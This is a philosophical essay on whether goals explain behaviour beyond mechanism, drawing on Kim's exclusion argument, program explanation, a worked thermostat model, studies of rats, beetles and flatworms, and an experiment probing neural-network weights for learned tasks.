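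In the extreme case, which Kodaj calls maximally spooky, the disposition doesn't reduce even to other properties of the system. A rat with such a disposition would reach the food from one entrance, from a very different entrance, past a barrier and over a hurdle. No mechanism would connect these abilities, and they would have nothing in common except that they all led to the food. Kodaj infers that the goal would then partly ground the rat's activity. But what identifies a disposition need not explain it. We identify fragility by reference to breaking, but a vase isn't fragile because of a breakage that may never happen.

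### Looking for goals in a network's weights

If a system's goals depend on its surroundings, anyone who looks only inside the system may miss them. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, make this argument against researchers who try to detect an artificial agent's goals from its internal states. In one of their examples, a mouse learns to search for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. In another, a therapist tells a client that she is really looking for recognition. In a third, an astronaut believes she is travelling to the Evening Star, and an astronomer tells her it is Venus.

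The examples don't all support the same conclusion. The therapist's client may be unaware of a goal that is nevertheless in her brain, so her case shows only that people can be wrong about their goals. The mouse is a better example because we can imagine an exact copy of it. The original could be in a maze where the yellow things are cheese, and the copy in a maze where they are lemons. If the first is searching for cheese and the second isn't, their goals differ although their insides match. But we could equally say that both are searching for something yellow and that only one will enjoy it. The astronaut is like the missile. Her duplicate in a solar system where a different planet shone in the evening would be travelling to a different planet, even if both had the same thoughts about where they were going.

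Rajcic and Søgaard also ran an experiment in which they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks. A neural network is a program that computes an output from an input using adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts the weights until the output is right. Each task was to separate two clusters of artificial data points. Rajcic and Søgaard chose clusters that a straight boundary could separate, so that training was sure to succeed. They then gave the networks' raw weights to other programs, called probes, which had to work out which task each network had learned. They tested the probes on networks the probes had not seen before.

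Once there were enough networks for a meaningful result, neither linear probes, which can only add up the weights in fixed proportions, nor more flexible non-linear probes did better than chance, which is 50 per cent if each task has the same number of networks. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the probes' limitations may be responsible, but they suspect that so many different sets of weights can realise the same goal that most pairs of goals can't be told apart from the weights alone.

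A probe can fail when different sets of weights perform the same task. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another, and that one task requires multiplying by 6 and a second requires multiplying by −6. The weights 2 and 3 perform the first task, and so do −2 and −3. The weights 2 and −3 perform the second, and so do −2 and 3. Each weight averages 0 for both tasks, so no linear probe can classify all four networks correctly. The network's own weights are still enough to identify the task, since their product is 6 or −6. A non-linear probe could learn to multiply them, but with many more weights it might need far more than 1,000 examples.

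The same is true of the real experiment. If a network performs well only on the task it learned, someone with examples of both tasks can run the network on them to find out which one it learned. Its weights and connections determine everything it does with an input, so a probe's failure doesn't mean the information is missing. But if one boundary happened to separate the clusters in both tasks, a network might perform well on both, and running it would not reveal which one it had learned.

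The probes had to identify the task each network was trained on, which is a fact about its past. Two networks could in principle learn different tasks and end up with identical weights, as Swampman and an ordinary person could have identical bodies. If a network's goal is the task it was trained on, the goal depends on the network's history, and no probe of the weights could be sure of finding it. If its goal is what its present organisation tends to bring about, the two networks have the same goal. It is also questionable whether these networks have goals at all, because a trained network that only sorts points doesn't compensate for any disturbance.

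The experiment therefore bears on multiple realisation more than on surroundings, which Rajcic and Søgaard did not vary. To test whether a network's goal depends on its surroundings, they would have to put exact copies of one network in different settings. For example, the same output could open a door in one building and lock a door in another. The copies would bring about different outcomes, but we would still have to decide whether either outcome was the network's goal.

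Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because any measurement reflects the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. Their other arguments include the difficulty of telling whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese or any cheese. But a mouse's dependence on its surroundings doesn't make its goal subjective. A coin's weight depends on which planet it is on, but anyone who weighs it there will get the same result.

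## Decide whether naming the goal explains anything the mechanism does not

A heavy coin tips a scale that a light one doesn't, so a coin's weight makes a difference to what happens. It is harder to say what difference a goal makes. Suppose a biologist has traced every step of a rat's left turn, from food molecules reaching its nose to nerve cells firing and muscles contracting. If each step was enough to cause the next, the biologist seems to have explained the turn already, and adding that the rat turned left to get the food doesn't seem to explain anything more.

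### The exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into an argument about minds. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* gives the example of Jennie, who eats a peach. Many philosophers think that her eating has a mental cause, which supervenes on a physical cause but is distinct from it. They also accept that the physical cause is enough by itself to bring about the eating. Kim asked what the mental cause could then contribute.

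The same argument about the rat has four premises:

- Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause.
- The rat's goal is distinct from the physical causes of its movements.
- No event has two sufficient causes at once unless it is overdetermined, as when two bullets hit a man at the same moment and either would have killed him.
- The rat's movements are not overdetermined every time it looks for food.

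Together these imply that the goal doesn't cause the left turn.

Nagel would have avoided the conclusion by rejecting the second premise, because he reduced goals to organisation. Someone who believed in Kodaj's "spooky" goals would probably reject the first. Kim was arguing against the popular view that everything is physical but minds don't reduce to physics, and many people would say the same about goals.

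Critics have objected that the argument would also rule out ordinary causes, such as heat melting butter. Kim answered that whole objects have powers that their parts lack. A ten-kilogram rock can break a window that none of its grains could break. The rock's weight is a higher-level property, because it belongs to the whole. Kim's argument concerns higher-order properties, which a thing has by having some other property that plays a certain role. For example, a pill is a sedative if it has some chemical property that makes people sleepy. Since the chemical property already causes the sleepiness, being a sedative seems to add nothing to the cause.

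The regulated room's goal can be described as a higher-level property of the room, that of having a thermometer that controls a heater, or as a higher-order property, that of having some arrangement or other that keeps the air near 20 degrees. Kim's argument threatens only the higher-order property.

### Two changes to the heated room

The philosopher James Woodward holds, roughly, that X causes Y if an experimenter could change Y by changing X, as long as the change doesn't affect Y by some other route. To apply this to the regulated room, suppose that it is −10 outside and that the heater burns gas. Write *S* for the thermostat's setting, which has been 20 until now. The temperature settles when

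2,000 + 900(*S* − *T*) = 100(*T* + 10), so *T* = 1 + 0.9*S*.

With the setting at 20, the room is at 19 degrees. If an engineer replaces the gas heater with an electric one that gives the same output at every thermometer reading, the equation doesn't change and the room stays at 19. If someone instead moves the setting from 20 to 15, the room settles at 14.5. By Woodward's standard, the setting is a cause of the room's temperature and the choice of fuel is not.

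The two heaters have to give the same output at every reading, not just at the reading that night, when both give 2,900 watts. An electric heater fixed at 2,900 watts would hold the room at 19 degrees only until the weather changed.

Other details of the mechanism do matter. Suppose the new heater adds only 400 watts for each degree the room is below the setting. The setting is still 20, but the room now settles at 18. The room's temperature depends on how strongly the heater responds as well as on the setting, but not on what the heater burns.

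Kim could object that turning the dial also changes the thermostat's physical state, and that this state does all the causing. Butterfield (2012), in *Laws, Causation and Dynamics at Different Levels*, endorses a reply by Lawrence Shapiro and Elliott Sober. To find out whether X contributes to Y, an experimenter changes X while holding fixed anything that causes both. But nobody can hold X's realiser fixed while changing X. A thermostat can't be set to 15 while every part of it stays as it was at 20. So it makes no sense to ask what the setting would do apart from its realiser.

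Butterfield thinks this defeats the exclusion argument. It does show that Kim's demand is unfair, but it may also help Kim. If the setting can't change unless its realiser changes, perhaps the two are the same thing on that occasion, in which case the goal is not distinct from the mechanism.

### Causes that fit their effects

A cause should be specific enough to produce its effect, but no more specific than that. In an example that Butterfield adapts from Stephen Yablo, a bull flies into a rage when it sees a matador's red cape nearby. (Real bulls respond more to the cape's movement than its colour, but that doesn't affect the argument.) The cape happens to be crimson and three metres away, but the bull would have been just as angry at another shade of red. The cause of its rage was therefore seeing a red cape nearby, not seeing a crimson one at three metres.

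How specific the cause should be depends on the effect we want to explain. If the effect is that the room is at exactly 19 degrees, the cause is a setting of exactly 20. If the effect is that the room is within G, between 18 and 22 degrees, a setting of 20 is too specific, like crimson. Any setting from about 18.9 to 23.3 would have kept the room within G that night, so the cause is that the setting was somewhere in that range.

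Christian List and Peter Menzies use this idea to reverse the exclusion argument. On their view, a cause is something without which the effect wouldn't have happened. If one molecule in the thermostat had been out of place, its physical state would have been slightly different, but it would still have been set to 20 and the room would still have been at 19 degrees. So the setting is a cause of the temperature, but the exact physical state is not.

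This works only if something else would have realised the goal in the absence of the actual mechanism. Suppose a rat remembers where the food is through a single nerve pathway. If damaging the pathway would have destroyed the memory, the rat wouldn't have turned left without the pathway, so the pathway is a cause after all. Experimenters have to settle such cases one at a time, and Butterfield agrees that we can't use a general principle to identify the levels at which there are causes.

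The argument also depends on what it means to cause something. Some philosophers think a cause produces its effect, as one billiard ball moves another by hitting it. They would say the crimson cape enraged the bull because light from that cape reached the bull's eyes. On their view, it doesn't matter whether a scarlet cape would have done the same.

### Ensuring that something does the job

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit offer a reply that these philosophers can accept. In *Program Explanation* (1990), they reject the assumption that a property can be relevant to an effect only by helping to produce it. Suppose a sealed flask cracks when the water in it boils. A particular fast molecule broke the glass, but the boiling was also relevant because it ensured that some molecule or other would hit the glass hard enough to crack it. Jackson and Pettit say that the boiling "programs for" the cracking.

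In *The Program Model, Difference-makers, and the Exclusion Problem*, Pettit defines a higher-level property as programming for an effect if its actual realiser produces a realiser of the effect, and any other possible realiser would have done so too. The property makes a difference to the effect if, in addition, its absence programs for the absence of the effect.

On the cold night, a setting of 20 programs for the room being within G, because a dial or a digital display set to 20 would work equally well. But it doesn't make a difference in Pettit's sense, because a setting of 21 would also have kept the room within G. Having a setting between 18.9 and 23.3 both programs for the room being within G and makes a difference to it.

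Pettit argues that programming answers Kim more simply than difference-making does. But programming lets in irrelevant details. Being a red thermostat set to 20 also programs for G, since any such thermostat would keep this room within G, even though the colour is irrelevant. Difference-making excludes the colour, because a blue thermostat would work just as well. Programming is also trivial if we define a state such as "seeking food" by its result.

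Bliss and Fernandez (2010), in *Program explanation and higher-order properties*, argue that program explanation has another limit. It can account for the autonomy of the special sciences when those sciences cite higher-level properties, but not when they cite higher-order ones. If they are right, Jackson and Pettit can defend an explanation that cites the room's thermometer and heater, but not one that cites its having some arrangement or other that keeps it warm. This matters to a biologist who wants one explanation for rats and octopuses, because the animals may share only the higher-order property of having some arrangement that gets them to food.

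### What the future temperature contributes

A critic can accept everything said so far about the thermostat's setting and still deny that the goal explains anything, because the dial's present position, rather than the room's future warmth, controls the heater.

The critic is right that the later warmth isn't a cause. A defender of goals can reply that mentioning the outcome is a way of describing the thermostat's present state. If an engineer says that the thermostat is set for 20 degrees, people who have never seen the metal strip inside it can predict roughly how warm the room will be in a frost or with a window ajar. Most people couldn't predict that if she told them only the angle at which the strip is bent.

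These predictions can be wrong in ways that a description of the mechanism would avoid. When a lamp warmed the thermometer by five degrees, the air settled at 15.5 although the setting was 20. Block makes a similar comparison with computers. A fault in a program explains the same error in every computer that runs it, whatever the hardware. But a description of the program leaves out vibration, so it can't explain an error caused by shaking the machine.

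### A causal link that is itself a cause

On a more ambitious defence, the future warmth causes nothing, but the fact that heating warms rooms may be among the causes of the heating. Koons's *Teleology as Higher-Order Causation* develops a definition from Charles Taylor and Larry Wright that resembles Wright's definition of function. B occurs for the sake of G when B tends to bring about G and occurs because of that tendency. Koons calls this higher-order causation because the causal link between B and G is itself one of the causes of B.

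Ruth Millikan objected that nobody had explained how a truth about the present could cause something else in the present. Her selected-effect theory avoids the difficulty by citing instances of B from the past. Koons replies that B's tendency to bring about G is a timeless fact about what leads to what, not a present event.

To show how such a fact could be a cause, he divides the world into "situations", parts of the world that contain some facts and leave out others. In his simpler model, the total cause of an event is an earlier situation with enough facts in it to guarantee the event, including facts about what leads to what. To test whether a causal link was one of the causes, we leave it out and ask whether the remaining facts would still be enough. Birds have wings partly because wings let their ancestors fly and so survive. Without the link between wings and flight, the remaining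 facts wouldn't be enough to guarantee that today's birds have wings.

We can try a rough version of this test on the heater by breaking the link between its output and the room's warmth. If someone diverts all of its warm air out of the window, the heater keeps running, and as the room cools to −10, the thermostat raises the heater's output to 29,000 watts. The extra output evidently doesn't depend on whether it warms the room. The link mattered only earlier, when someone chose to install a thermostat because heaters warm rooms. A rat that presses a lever for food eventually stops if the pellets stop coming, so its pressing does depend on the link between pressing and food, through what the rat has learned. The abandoned shed that a storm turned into a thermostat fails the test completely, because nobody chose its thermostat for any reason.

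The definition is also too broad, as Koons admits. Ice in a crack in a rock can keep the crack open, and the open crack lets the ice stay. The ice is therefore there partly because it keeps the crack open, but hardly anyone would say that this is what the ice is for. Koons excludes this case by also requiring that a thing's functions mostly support one another, and that this mutual support help explain why things of that kind exist.

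Koons makes another change to deal with a "swamp-bird", which, like Swampman, has no ancestors. He says that its wings are for flying, because something with its internal organisation would very probably have come from natural selection. Most people would want that answer, but it weakens the theory. The link between wings and flight didn't cause this bird's wings. They count as being for flying only because of how such wings usually arise, so the higher-order cause plays no part in this case.

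Koons replies directly to the exclusion argument that a mental cause and its physical realiser are not like the two bullets. He says an event is overdetermined only if its two causes are causally unrelated and share no parts, or if the relevant properties are logically independent. A mental state and its realiser meet neither condition. This is a good reason to reject Kim's comparison. But Koons also accepts that whenever we can explain behaviour by its functions, we can also explain it in purely physical terms, and that the physical explanation is in some sense more fundamental. So even if goals are causes, we don't need to mention them to explain how the rat's body moved.

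### Explaining the means without causing them

Perhaps goals can explain without causing anything. Denis Walsh, a philosopher of biology, argues that a goal can explain the means to it because reaching the goal requires those means in the circumstances. In *Organisms as Agents*, Nahas (2025) builds on a closely related view, the ecological account of agency, which treats teleological explanations as non-causal, and contrasts it with the self-maintenance account, which treats them as causal.

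Suppose someone asks why the heater is giving 2,900 watts. One answer traces the causes along the wire from the thermometer to the heater. Another, which doesn't trace any causes, is that the room at 19 degrees loses 2,900 watts to outside air at −10, so no other steady output would keep it at 19.

Explanations of this kind exist outside biology. In an example from the philosopher Marc Lange, a mother can't share 23 strawberries equally among three children without cutting any, and arithmetic explains why. But arithmetic couldn't have been different, whereas the thermostat's setting could. If someone moves it to 15, the heater's output falls to 2,450 watts, so by Woodward's standard the setting is a cause of the output. If Walsh's goal is a state of the system, it seems to be a cause too. If it is an outcome instead, something about the system must make that outcome the goal, and the obvious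 candidate is again a present state such as the setting.

A further problem is that we can explain where a marble rests in a steady breeze by saying that it's the one place where the forces on it balance. That explanation has the same form as the one about 2,900 watts, but few people would call it teleological. Nahas avoids this result by allowing teleological explanations only for agents, described as pursuing a way of life through many activities that fit together over a life cycle. Nahas also sees a risk that the ecological account won't specify clearly enough when it applies. If we have to know already that something is an agent, explaining its behaviour by its goals can't help us find out whether it has any. But for an animal that has passed the other tests, such as the rat, the goal does explain why it took one route and not the other, which a list of muscle contractions leaves unexplained.

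### Classifying what is to be explained

Asking why the rat's muscles contracted is different from asking why it took a route that led to food, even if both questions are about the same movements. Enç and Adams use a difference of this kind in *Functions and Goal Directedness* (1992) to say what goals contribute.

Their problem is in one way harder than Kim's. Some theories base functions on the past, and others on likely future benefits. For both kinds, they ask how a property could explain anything if it doesn't supervene on what the system is now disposed to do. On the selected-effect theory, for example, the first cell to swim up a sugar gradient lacks the goal that its identical descendant has, yet the two swim exactly the same way.

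Enç and Adams find no easy answer in either kind of theory, and they think goals raise the same question as functions. They conclude that having a function or a goal matters because it gives us a different way to classify the things we want to explain, and that it doesn't bring about effects through any special causal mechanism.

An example from Alan Garfinkel (1981) shows how much the classification can matter. A fox eats a rabbit. This fox ate it at this moment because the rabbit came within reach. A better explanation of why the rabbit got eaten at all is that there were many foxes, so if it had avoided this one, another would probably have caught it. The size of the fox population didn't help this fox catch the rabbit, and it doesn't compete with the encounter as an explanation, because the two explain different things.

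Similarly, suppose that in ten runs a rat turns left six times, turns right three times and climbs a hurdle once. Each of these three kinds of movement needs its own explanation in terms of nerves and muscles. But if we classify the runs by goal, all ten are attempts to reach the food, and that goal explains why the rat headed toward the food each time. This answer is compatible with all four of Kim's premises if we read it as denying that the goal is a further cause of any movement.

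The weakness is that anyone can invent a classification. We could group the rat's runs by whether they took place on a Tuesday, but that wouldn't explain anything because it wouldn't support further predictions. Grouping them by goal does. If an experimenter makes the food repulsive, a rat that was running to get it should stop turning left, turning right and climbing. How far such predictions extend from one species to another depends on how much their mechanisms have in common, as Kim argued about kinds.

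Classifying cells by ancestry helps less with present behaviour, since it puts two cells that will always do the same thing in different classes. It helps more with predicting what happens to a lineage, because a trait that selection has been maintaining is likely to decline once selection stops, as the eyes of cave fish did. So on the selected-effect theory, the descendant's goal helps explain why there are so many cells like it, but not why it swam up the gradient today.

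### How far a mechanism extends

In *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, Babcock and McShea (2023) claim that a mechanistic explanation of a goal-directed system leaves out one of the causes of its behaviour. When researchers fitted dung beetles with small shields that hid the Milky Way, the beetles lost their sense of direction. According to Babcock and McShea, a mechanistic explanation covers only the beetle's nerves and muscles, so it omits the larger field that guides the beetle.

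But a mechanism may include the animal's surroundings. Babcock and McShea themselves quote Carl Craver's definition of a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they exhibit the phenomenon to be explained. That definition doesn't require the entities to be inside an animal. If the phenomenon is rolling a ball in a straight line at night, the mechanism can include starlight as well as eyes and legs. The experiment with the shields is a standard kind of test for whether something belongs to a mechanism, in which researchers remove it and see whether the phenomenon stops.

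The heated room's surroundings are just as easy to include. With *E* for the outdoor temperature, the balance gives

*T* = 2 + 0.9*S* + 0.1*E*.

An engineer who left out *E* would predict the wrong temperature, but adding it doesn't require a new kind of explanation.

Babcock and McShea also argue that some fields have no parts for a mechanistic explanation to cite. They follow Stuart Glennan, who observed that nobody can alter an electromagnetic field at a single point. The field may therefore have no mechanism underneath it, but it can still be part of a larger one. For example, we can explain how a compass works by citing its needle, its pivot and the Earth's magnetic field, without dividing the field into parts.

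Their best biological evidence comes from Michael Levin's work on flatworms. When researchers cut off a worm's head and tail and altered the electrical state of what was left, the worm could grow back with a head at each end. After further cuts, it grew two heads again, although its genes hadn't changed. These experiments are strong evidence against explaining a worm's shape by its genes alone, but not against mechanistic explanation, since the electrical pattern is inside the worm and biologists can include it in the mechanism alongside the genes.

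Caribou are a less obvious example, because the mosquitoes that often drive their migration are much smaller than they are. Mosquitoes in the Alaskan Arctic together weigh about 96 million pounds at their summer peak and can take up to 300 millilitres of blood a day from one caribou. Babcock and McShea treat the whole population as a field, because the herd moves towards places with fewer mosquitoes and isn't responding to any particular one. Yablo's red cape suggests a simpler way to put this. The same number of other mosquitoes would have driven the herd the same way, so their density fits the effect better than a list of individual insects does, although the density still works through individual bites.

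Babcock and McShea describe the pursuit of a future outcome as a riddle in time, and think the size of fields solves it. Wherever a turtle strays, it is still within the Earth's magnetic field, which directs it back. This explains well how a turtle can keep correcting its course without any influence from the future. A mechanist can also accept this explanation, because the field acts on the turtle's senses throughout the journey.

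### Description or useful fiction

If a system's mechanism and surroundings account for its every movement, talk of goals might be only a convenience. Kertész discusses biologists who take this view. Michael Ghiselin, for instance, held that Darwin's purposive language was only metaphor, and once called its use in Darwin's book on orchids "metaphysical satire". Others treat such statements as shorthand and would replace them with evolutionary descriptions when accuracy matters.

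Kertész agrees with these critics that evolution isn't a guided process, but argues that organisms can have purposes even if the process that produced them had none. He also argues that explaining something in simpler terms doesn't show that it is unreal. Learning that the film star Charles Bronson was born Charles Dennis Buchinsky doesn't show that Bronson didn't exist. Chemists abandoned phlogiston, the substance that burning things supposedly gave off, because there was no such thing. Kertész thinks purposes are more like temperature, which physicists explained in simpler terms but did not abandon. One of his reasons is that attributing goals to animals and people is a reliable way to predict what they will do.

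A description can predict reliably and still be false. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the positions of the planets quite well using circles that don't exist. Kertész therefore also needs to identify something real that talk of goals describes. His candidate, self-maintaining organisation, is too general to determine a particular goal. The regulated room is a better example in this respect, because something in the thermostat makes the setting 20, and an engineer can find it and change it.

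If goals are identical to some such organisation, Kim's argument doesn't apply, because the goal isn't distinct from the physical cause. A full account of the mechanism and its surroundings would then include all the facts that make it true that the system has a goal. Someone with that account might still not notice that the system has one, just as someone could know the speed of every molecule in a gas without having worked out its temperature.

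Some followers of Kant take an intermediate position. They hold that biologists should think about organisms as if someone had designed them, because this helps uncover their mechanisms, but that the purposes aren't real. The method can help. William Harvey reportedly worked out that the blood circulates by asking what the valves in the veins were for. Kertész argues that Kant denied the reality of natural purposes partly because the physics of his time didn't allow for parts that produce one another in a circle. Scientists can now describe such circles without supposing that anything causes itself, since each round of self-maintenance causes the next. This removes one of Kant's reasons for treating purposes as only an aid to research, but it doesn't prove that they are real.

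The strongest evidence that goals aren't fictional is that people can be wrong about them. A claim about where Sherlock Holmes lived can only be checked against the stories. But even if every observer agreed that a rat was pressing a lever to get one kind of pellet, they could all be wrong, and a devaluation experiment like Adams and Dickinson's could show it.
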